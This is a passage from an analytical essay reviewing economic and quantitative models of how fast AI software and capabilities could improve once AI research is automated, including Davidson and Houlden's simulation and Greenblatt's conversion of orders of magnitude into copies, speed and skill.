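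These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. In their baseline estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers in private business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points. They also mark the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

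Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, disagrees with Jones about how tightly growth will be constrained. Bayesian Investor reports 13 percent growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, but expects automation to happen sooner and therefore predicts at least 30 percent by then.

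### Growth when compute can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model in which compute takes the place of capital. The amount of each task that gets done is:

x = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work on that task. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite α. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise this definition because it puts AGI in economic terms that other economists can analyse.

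Restrepo also relaxes the condition that machines must do everything. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, running logistics and doing science. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of it. Growth therefore only has to wait for the last bottleneck. After that, if we leave out supplementary work that people still do, output is:

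output = A × (compute + human labour measured in compute)

Output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does the research, the rate is higher:

growth rate of output = growth rate of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 30 percent a year and β = 3, output grows 40 percent a year.

Restrepo concludes that automating every task doesn't have to produce an explosion in growth, even if AI does all the science. That result depends on compute growing at a constant rate regardless of the rest of the economy. If a richer economy bought more compute, the extra compute would produce more ideas, which would raise output further. This feedback makes growth explode in Korinek and Suh's model. Restrepo's steady growth and their singularity are therefore less contradictory than they appear.

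Restrepo's figures also show how long people could remain important. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, though the latter figure is from 2023 and now out of date. If replacing a person takes 10^16, matching eight billion people would take about 8 × 10^25. That is almost five OOMs above the 2023 level, and until compute reaches it, output would grow much more slowly than compute. He also cites a long-run limit of 10^54. Near that level, human labour would be a negligible part of the total, and with A constant, every further OOM of compute would add almost exactly one OOM of output.

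In Restrepo's model, the compute needed for each task (α) settles at a fixed value, so AI software eventually stops getting more efficient. If software kept improving, α would keep falling, and a tenfold fall at every task would eventually raise output as much as ten times the compute. Restrepo's growth rates are therefore too low for any period after full automation in which software is still improving.

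*GATE* adds some of the frictions that these models leave out. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find and lasting growth needs more and more research input. It also calculates how much people invest and includes the cost of adjusting to new investment, which should soften the sudden jump in growth that an AK model predicts. However, its list of tasks is fixed, so after full automation the automated share can't rise and no new tasks appear. We can read its results beyond that point as estimates of how much of the existing kinds of work an economy could do, but not as evidence about work that people can't do.

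### Twice as good or twice as many

Aghion and colleagues explicitly model superintelligence in one of their examples. They represent intelligence as a productivity level shared by all cognitive tasks and let AI raise its own level through the same kind of explosive equation they use for ideas. Intelligence can then become infinite while output does not, because physical tasks are still essential. For output to explode too, the superintelligence must be able to keep finding ways to make physical work more productive, and a firm physical limit would prevent that.

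In Korinek and Suh's model, AI would exceed the human range when the automation index passed the most complex human task. But the model has no tasks beyond that point, so raising the index further adds nothing to output. They suggest that people might still give up a job they had reserved for themselves if machines did it far better, for instance if machines proved to be much fairer judges. Even this would only automate a task already in the model.

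In the model, workers can differ in two ways. One economist may be able to write papers that are too difficult for another, or both may write equally difficult papers while one works twice as fast. We would need this distinction to describe superhuman AI, but the model applies it only to people.

Restrepo assumes that "quantity has a quality all its own." His example is an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, is always available and knows the patient perfectly. He argues that enough compute could make up for its lack of human touch. In the equation, this therapist is a large amount of compute spent on an ordinary task. He treats superintelligence as separate from AGI and doesn't model it.

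Jones and Tonetti ask whether a better computer is like having twice as many old computers or more like giving its user extra time. Their answer is that it raises the productivity of capital at the tasks where people use computers. With people no longer needed, the amount of a task that gets done is then:

x = productivity of each AI × number of AIs

Only the AIs' total productivity goes into the CES function, so one AI with a productivity of 2 gives the same output as two AIs with a productivity of 1 each. Likewise, a million ordinary AIs are equivalent to a thousand AIs that are each a thousand times as productive.

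The models can therefore represent any amount of output per task, but they can't represent the difference between better work and more work. If the task is proving theorems, a thousand routine proofs might receive the same x as one proof that no mathematician could have found, or the single proof might receive a far larger x. An economist could choose a value for that proof, but would have to base the choice on something outside the model. Whether such a number could capture what is superhuman about the proof is a separate question about measuring ability by human tasks.

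Adding tasks that only a superhuman AI could do can reduce measured output when tasks are complements, as Jones and Tonetti point out, because every new task is another potential weak link. Take a CES function that adds the tasks up instead of averaging them, with ρ = −0.5. Two tasks at one unit each give an output of 2^(−2), or 0.25. A third task at one unit lowers this to 0.11, and even an unlimited amount of the third task only brings it back to 0.25. In this example, measured output can at best stay the same, even though the economy can do something new.

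Averaging would let output rise, but only by making each of the old tasks less important. Jones and Tonetti instead treat inventions as new procedures for doing old tasks, much as a tractor is a new way to till the soil. They also explored adding a second layer to the model, in which new kinds of goods are valuable in themselves and can require new tasks. They left it out because it made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions unchanged. This layer could matter more for superhuman work, since it would let output rise because AI had made something new.

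## How far software could improve after AI research is automated

Growth theorists usually treat better AI software as one term in an equation for output, but Davidson and Houlden (2025) study it by itself in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* "Software" here means every source of AI progress other than more compute, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. They simulate how much the software improves after AI takes over all the research inside an AI company, with the company's computing power held fixed. They conclude that software alone would probably deliver more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year.

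At the starting point, a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI researchers that are equally skilled on average and think 30 times as fast. AI may reach this point before it can do all cognitive work.

### The feedback loop

Without their constants, the model's equations are:

software improvement per unit of time = R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

L = S

S is the level of software and R is research input, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). Because AI does all the research, L grows in step with S, while C stays constant. The exponent λ represents the penalty for researchers working in parallel, α is the weight of labour relative to compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

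Together these make the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so the exponent is 0.05 and each doubling of software speeds up progress by about 3.5 percent. If β were 0.35, each doubling would slow progress by about 3.4 percent.

Davidson and Houlden mostly use the ratio r = λα/β, the returns to software research. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative cognitive research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

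A doubling of software is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips would. The model therefore converts gains in skill into an equivalent number of copies, much as the growth models do.

### The initial speed-up

The first parameter is how much faster software improves once AI takes over the research, compared with 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

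A simple calculation gives a 15-fold speed-up in progress. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because of the parallel-work penalty. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson and Houlden's estimate is lower than all of these because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements already.

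### Returns to software research

The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The starting point is Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjust it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, unadjusted | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
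| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

These adjustments leave r at about 1.2, close to where it began, and several of them are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value above which progress accelerates. The first doubles r because Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 instead of 2 and leaving the other steps alone gives an r of about 1.02, so progress would barely accelerate.

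They also estimate r by counting only the savings in running AI, leaving capability out, and get roughly 1 to 2. This is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend entirely on the conversion from capability to copies.

### Effective limits

Software can't keep improving forever, because hardware limits what it can do. No software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert, for example. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI research.

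They use human learning as a halfway mark. A person's brain performs around 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, a gap of 4 OOMs. They widen this to 2 to 6 OOMs. (The 10^28 is physical computation, so it isn't comparable with the Full Takeoff Model's 10^36 effective FLOP.)

Human learning is not the best possible either, and they list what might improve on it:

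| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10× |
| Better presented and more advanced data | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10× |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30× |
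| Direct communication between AIs | 3 to 10× |

The gains add up to between 4 and 14 OOMs, if a factor of three counts as half an OOM. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

The largest item comes from a rule that language models should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. By that rule the brain is severely undertrained, though the rule may not apply to brains at all.

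### A run at median values

The simulation advances one software doubling at a time. After each doubling it adds the time taken, lowers r by a fixed amount, and calculates how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p equals λα, or 0.3 at the median. The fixed reduction in r is set so that r reaches zero at the effective limit.

Software had recently been doubling every three months by Davidson and Houlden's measure, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11.4 days. If r is 1.2, the exponent is −0.05 and the second doubling takes 11.0 days.

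We also need the number of doublings before the limit. Davidson and Houlden put the median distance at 11 years of AI progress. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so 11 years of overall progress equals 22 years of software progress. At four doublings a year that makes 88, and r falls by about 0.014 each time. The run then looks like this, with each year of overall progress counted as one OOM:

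| OOMs gained | Months elapsed | r | Time for next doubling (days) | Software progress compared with recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 | 8× |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9 | 10× |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 9 | 11× |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 10 | 9× |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 14 | 7× |
| 5 | 15.0 | 0.65 | 27 | 3× |
| 6 | 26 | 0.55 | 79 | 1.2× |

Progress speeds up for about five months, until r falls below 1, and then slows. The first year yields about 4.4 OOMs. Most of that gain comes from the initial eightfold jump in pace, since the feedback loop only raises the pace from 8 to just under 11 times the old human pace. After just over two years, progress has slowed to nearly the old human pace, with five of the 11 OOMs still ahead. By the seventh OOM, each doubling takes more than a year.

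### Results and conversion to OOMs

Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat one year of progress as one OOM. Their results are then:

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Effective compute | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
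| At least 3 years | 3 OOMs | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 10 OOMs | 18% | 12% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so the one-year chances are about 60 and 20 percent. They also put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60 percent. This is a separate estimate, because a large enough initial jump can produce three years of progress even if the pace falls afterward.

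Ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress in a year would require software's limits to be far off and returns to research to stay favourable until software gets close to them. Thirty would require either 30 OOMs of room for software to improve or a new kind of AI that improves without much more effective compute. The researchers who ran the simulations roughly estimate that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts about ten OOMs in 13 months, which puts it among the most aggressive fifth of their simulations.

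Three years of overall progress is 3 OOMs of effective training compute, but it takes 24 of the model's software doublings, which is as useful to research as having 17 million times as many copies, or about 7 OOMs more. Reading the 3 OOMs as a thousandfold increase in research labour would therefore greatly underestimate the forecast. The conversion doesn't determine how a given gain, such as the millionfold increase that forecasters often discuss, divides into copies, speed and skill.

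Two variations of the model give similar chances of three years of progress in one year. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain each new generation of AI changes the chances by no more than two percentage points. Letting AI speed up research gradually before full automation raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18 to 32 percent, but that version also uses a higher r and more distant limits.

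### How much depends on the limits

Davidson and Houlden call the distance to effective limits a "massive remaining uncertainty," and past gains offer little support for the top of their range. They cite a gain of 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and found no examples of much larger gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the gain from 2019 to 2026 at 700 times, or 2.8 OOMs. Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM.

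Davidson and Houlden reply that some of the items on their list could be larger than their upper estimates. Their estimates also concern how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute, whereas the GPT-2 figures concern how little compute is needed to reproduce an old capability. Reductions in the compute needed for an old capability could run out much sooner.

Progress in the first year varies much less than the limit does. With the other parameters at their medians, a limit of 4 OOMs gives about 2.8 OOMs in the first year, and a limit of 30 gives about 6.7. The assumption that r falls steadily on the way to the limit has a much larger effect. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the limit, the median run would cover all 11 OOMs in ten and a half months. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might hold up until the last OOM, or worsen while software is still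 far from the limit because researchers lack the compute for very large experiments. No one has evidence that would settle which is closer to the truth.

Software progress may also meet several limits in turn. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, even eliminating the compute used by one would only double overall efficiency. Progress would be fast at first, then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

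### Compute for experiments

In Davidson and Houlden's formula for research input, more labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. With α at 0.5, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research input. If we replace their formula with a CES function that uses equal weights and ρ = −0.5, the same labour gives only 3.7 times the input, and no amount of labour can give more than 4 times. The feedback loop would then stop early, even if software were still far from its limits.

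Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used only 10 percent. They also describe an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute.

Davidson and Houlden reply that the most informative experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies have not been able to run more of these experiments over time, yet software has kept improving. Techniques applied after the main training run also need fewer large experiments. Davidson and Houlden still lower r from 4 to 3 to allow for the shortage, and the survey answers behind the initial speed-up already take it into account. This is a reasonable case against an immediate bottleneck. But it relies on a period when total compute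 was growing quickly, so it is weaker evidence that labour could keep replacing experiments over many OOMs with compute fixed.

Fixed compute could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. To show why this matters, they give an extreme example:

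capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising A from 1,000 to a million does nothing unless T also increases.

Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs simply because they expected to have more compute each year. An AI working with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for different ones. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for the problem by cutting r, the return on research, from 3 to 1.7, based on a slower estimate of progress in image recognition. Their correction doesn't include a point beyond which better algorithms stop helping.

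### Better and more numerous chips

Compute would probably keep growing while AI improved the software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At that rate, compute would add 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs in the first year, much less than the 4.4 OOMs from software in the median run. Compute growth could still matter beyond this direct contribution if better algorithms need larger training runs.

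Over a longer period, hardware has more room to improve than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a companion study by Davidson and others, adds progress in chip technology and growth in chip production to the software loop. Restrepo cites figures that put the long-run limit on the world's computing power 33 OOMs above its 2023 level, about twice the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for software. Getting near that limit would take better chips, vastly more of them, and the factories and power stations to make and run them, so most of those OOMs couldn't arrive within a year of automated research.

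### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have not reached the point where the simulation starts. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The model also fell short of the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its staff are better placed than outsiders to see whether AI is replacing them.

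Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback already is. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and estimate the third term at about 6.5. With these values, research effort must rise by at least 15 percent for each point gained on the index.

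The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive when the company's best models scored about 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in February 2025. That is about 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

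The threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and a true fourfold gain would clear it. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

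*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a "recursive reproduction number." When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. This compounding can begin before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be fast without it.

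None of this directly contradicts Davidson and Houlden, who assume that AI has already replaced the researchers. But we can put Cunningham and colleagues' return to research, which is 1, into Davidson and Houlden's model. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, and cognitive labour has half the weight in research, so r is 1 × 2 × 0.5, or 1. On this rough calculation, progress would jump when AI took over the research and then hold a steady pace at first.

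There are also early signs of diminishing returns. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human programmers kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain. The data on how the agents' progress slowed come from a single run, and later systems may search for longer before they stall.

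These improvements may not spread to everything else AI does. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones need to feed back into research. They think narrow skills are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly at work that is harder to verify.

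## What each factor of ten buys in copies, speed and skill

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI software into an equivalent number of extra copies, so their simulation can't show how skilled any one copy is. In a June 2025 Redwood Research essay on effective compute, Ryan Greenblatt instead estimates how many more AIs a company could run for each factor of ten, how much faster they would think and how much better they would be at their work. This is the most explicit attempt to translate factors of ten into superhuman ability, though he warns that it is more speculative than his usual writing.

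### The rate per OOM

Greenblatt's median forecast is that AI software improves by about 6 orders of magnitude in the first year after a company going as fast as it can fully automates its research with AI. He equates this with about five years of progress at the earlier pace, when effective compute grew roughly 15-fold a year. The median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation gained less, about 4.4 orders of magnitude.

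For every OOM, he guesses that the company gets three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast. He describes the gain in skill either as a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as going from the 2,000th-best software engineer in the world to the 100th-best, or as a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs).

These rates describe one way to divide the gain, and Greenblatt doesn't claim it is the best. A company could put everything into skill, but he thinks that would raise the rate only to 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, because many discoveries make AI cheaper or faster without making it more capable. Over 6 OOMs, the company would give up a thousandfold increase in copies and a fourfold increase in speed for about one extra SD. Smaller, faster models also help the company fit the several generations of training it needs into the year.

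### From 20,000 copies to 20 million

In Greenblatt's example, the company can run 20,000 copies when it reaches full automation, each working 50 times as fast as a person. He gets the 50 by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for using extra compute or a cheaper model where it helps. That makes 60, which he rounds down. Each copy is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, and perhaps as good as the 100th-best person in similar professions.

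| | At full automation of AI research | After 6 more OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50× | 200× |
| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill in a typical research field | 1 SD below the best human | About 6 SDs above the best human |

Greenblatt rounds generously. Tripling the number of copies six times multiplies it by 729, and multiplying speed by 1.25 six times makes each copy 3.8 times as fast, so the unrounded total is 2.8 billion workers. The rounding matters little compared with the uncertainty in the rates.

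The last row is a sum. Six OOMs at 1.2 SDs each add 7.2 SDs, and the AI started 1 SD below the best human, so it ends 6.2 SDs above. In AI research, where it started only half an SD below, it ends nearly 7 SDs above.

### Why rank and SDs diverge

Within the human range, you can convert rank to SDs and back. In a profession of 2 million people whose abilities follow a normal distribution, the median person ranks 1 millionth. Someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone at 3 SDs about 2,700th, and someone at 4 SDs 63rd. The best person is just under 5 SDs above the median. Each additional SD improves rank by a larger factor, from about threefold between the median and 1 SD to more than fortyfold between 3 and 4 SDs.

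Past the best person there is nobody left to overtake, so Greenblatt imagines extra Earths. An AI that is ten times better in rank than the best human is as good as the best person you could find on ten Earths. Someone 6 SDs above the median is the best from about 500 Earths, and someone 7 SDs above is the best from about 400,000. Roughly, the two versions are:

rank version: share of people better than the AI = 10^(−a × OOMs)

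SD version: share of people better than the AI = 10^(−(b × OOMs)²)

Here a and b are constants. The share shrinks faster and faster in the SD version because of the square. The next table shows both versions in the same unit, for an AI that starts out as skilled as the 100th-best person in a field of 2 million.

| OOMs after full automation | Rank version: SDs above the best human | SD version: SDs above the best human |
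|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

After 6 OOMs, the AI is nearly three times as far above the best human in the SD version as in the rank version. Greenblatt thinks the SD version is better overall. He argues that the rank version moves too slowly above the human range, using the example of Go, where he expects the best program we could build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. But he thinks the SD version moves too fast around the level of top humans, where AI has historically progressed more slowly than that version predicts. If AI followed the rank version until it passed the best human, after about 2 OOMs, and the SD version from then on, it would be about 5 SDs above the best human after all 6 OOMs.

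The extra Earths are only an aid to intuition. An AI 6 SDs above the best human is 11 SDs above the median, and finding a person that good would take about 3 × 10^21 Earths. Human variation probably stops at 7 to 9 SDs, because the human brain limits how good a person can be. Greenblatt instead assumes that some underlying quantity makes one person better than another and that more effective compute can keep raising it.

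### Evidence from exams

The estimate of roughly 1 SD per OOM comes mainly from old OpenAI models. Greenblatt first compares GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with GPT-4, its 2023 successor. For each exam, he converts the models' percentiles among human test-takers to SDs and takes the difference. The gain was 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT (for law school), 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE (for graduate school), and 1.9 on AP calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so about 1 SD per OOM is a fair summary of these five results.

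Other exams give quite different results for the same two models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which qualifies American lawyers, rose from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th, a gain of 2.6 SDs. In *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023), the score on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons rose from the 3rd percentile to the 97th, or 3.8 SDs, although the share of correct answers only rose from 51 to 78 percent. If GPT-4 had 1.25 OOMs more effective compute, the gains on the exams range from 0.4 to 3 SDs per OOM.

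Part of the spread presumably comes from who takes the exams. Trainee surgeons have all studied much the same material, so a moderate gain in knowledge can move a model past nearly all of them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), citing a re-evaluation by Eric Martínez, describes a more specific problem with the bar exam result. The 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July and scored well below the usual candidate.

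Memorization may also account for some of the gain. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that we must assume GPT-4's training data included past bar questions and their answers, and that passing once reveals little about how it would handle a real client's problem. If GPT-4 had memorized more of the answers than GPT-3.5, the comparison overstates the gain in ability. Easy exams understate the gain. The top score in AP Biology counts as only the 85th percentile because 15 percent of students get it, so a much better model could not have scored higher.

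### Evidence from contests

Greenblatt finds a similar rate for o1-preview, o1 and o3, three OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 that reason at length before they answer. Each seems to have been about 1 SD better than its predecessor, both on the programming contest site Codeforces and on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. These figures cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. He suspects that scaling up the other stages too would have produced a gain of more than 1 SD.

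The Codeforces result looks less precise when converted to rating points. *CodeElo* (2025) reports that in November 2024 a rating of 1,088 was at the 51st percentile of human users and 1,462 was at the 84th, so one SD is a little under 400 points in that part of the scale. But a single model's rating can vary by that much between kinds of contest. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1,838 in educational rounds and 1,402 in the top division, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high ranges from 1,840 to 2,235.

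Most models in that comparison did better on problems that depend on knowledge and logic than on those that need an original observation. AI research needs many original observations, so a contest rating may overstate a model's research skill.

Contest results also reflect both a model's skill and how many attempts it makes. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3 ranks among the best human competitive programmers, although the best of them solved more problems. On one problem from a December 2023 contest, only 57 of o3's 1,162 attempts were correct. The problem still counts as solved because the researchers ranked all the attempts before choosing which to submit. Some of o3's rating therefore reflects runtime compute, which belongs under extra copies in Greenblatt's conversion, not SDs.

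None of these models clearly beat the best people on the relevant test. The evidence comes from AI progress through the human range, and Greenblatt applies it to the 6 standard deviations above that range.

### Evidence from brains

Greenblatt settles on 1.2 SDs instead of 1 partly because of evidence from brain size. People whose brains are 1 SD (about 12 percent) larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 successive increases of 12 percent, which implies a gain of 6 SDs (20 × 0.3). This is the gain per OOM of training compute if compute rises in proportion to brain size. If a larger system also needs more data, as language models do, then ten times the size takes a hundred times the compute, and the gain is 3 SDs per OOM.

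Davidson's figures give a similar result. *Takeoff speeds report* assigns a gain of 110 IQ points, or 7.3 SDs, to a model ten times larger. If the larger model takes a hundred times the compute, that is 3.7 SDs per OOM. Davidson also considers a case in which ten times the compute is enough, because people with bigger brains don't get more experience to learn from, and the rate is then 7.3 SDs per OOM.

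All of these numbers depend on a correlation that researchers have struggled to estimate precisely. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives estimates from 0.24 to 0.39, including 0.276 in a sample of 18,426 people from the UK Biobank. On the simpler of Greenblatt's assumptions, that range corresponds to 5 to 8 SDs per OOM. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled data on more than 26,000 people because earlier reviews had disagreed so much.

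The main problem is that the correlation between brain size and IQ may not show what extra size does, and a better estimate of it would not fix that. Men's and women's brains differ substantially in average size, yet their average intelligence differs very little or not at all, so other features of the brain probably make up for size. Greenblatt also notes that ageing and harmful mutations could shrink the brain and lower IQ by separate routes. He says he doesn't put much weight on this evidence, which seems right, but it still raises his estimate.

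### A check against human researchers

Greenblatt also estimates the gain without using OOMs. Suppose AI took two years, at the ordinary pace of progress, to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its few best researchers. If full automation then delivers five years of progress in one year, AI should improve by another 2.5 times that gap. He places the median employee 1.5 SDs above the middle of a field of 2 million and the few best at 4.5 SDs, so the gap is 3 SDs and the total gain is 7.5 SDs. His main method gives 7.2 SDs.

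The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the two years are an assumption. At 1.2 SDs per OOM and 1.2 OOMs a year, AI would take 2.1 years to cross a gap of 3 SDs, so assuming two years amounts to assuming the conversion rate. In another example, Greenblatt supposes that AI crosses the gap during 2027, when AI progress is already three times as fast as usual. The gap then represents three years of ordinary progress, so five more years of ordinary progress would add 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs.

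The method will be more useful once someone can measure how long the crossing takes, which will only be possible shortly before full automation. Greenblatt thinks it may then be the best way to forecast what comes after full automation. The method also works for quantities other than SDs, such as how much algorithmic progress a researcher gets from a given amount of computing power.

### Above the best human

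The human range may be a poor scale for measuring AI skill even if the rate of 1.2 is right. Greenblatt takes his SDs from exam candidates, contest programmers and, for IQ, the general population, then applies them to members of a single profession. Professionals have been selected over years, so they probably differ less from one another than the general population does, and 1 SD in the population could be several in the profession. He acknowledges the mismatch but doubts that it matters much compared with the other errors.

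AI also has a different mix of strengths from any person. Greenblatt expects that by the time it matches top experts across a whole profession, it might already be radically superhuman at some parts of the job. "Six SDs above the best human" could then be an average of extraordinary ability at some tasks and fairly ordinary ability at others. If the job requires both kinds of task, the ones the AI is weaker at will limit what it achieves.

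It is also unclear how much an extra SD is worth, because SDs measure where someone stands in a distribution, not how much they get done. A proofreader who already catches every error can't improve by another 6 SDs in any way an employer would notice. AI research looks more promising, because the best researchers seem to get far more out of the same experiments than the median researcher at the same company. Greenblatt therefore expects that returns won't drop immediately above the human range. But 6 SDs is larger than the gap between the median and best members of a profession, and he accepts that returns might fall sharply only a little way past the best human, without warning.

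His broader conclusion holds despite much of this. He thinks that AIs like those in his example would greatly outcompete all of humanity at cognitive work, and gives them about a 50 percent chance of making technological progress within a year that is as transformative as extreme versions of atomically precise manufacturing. Even if skill stopped improving at the level of the 100th-best human, there would still be the equivalent of 4 billion excellent researchers, each able to think 200 times as fast as a person. In Bostrom's terms, this would be collective and speed superintelligence. The claim that they would also have quality superintelligence depends on the SDs, which are the weakest part of the conversion.

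### What exponential costs rule out

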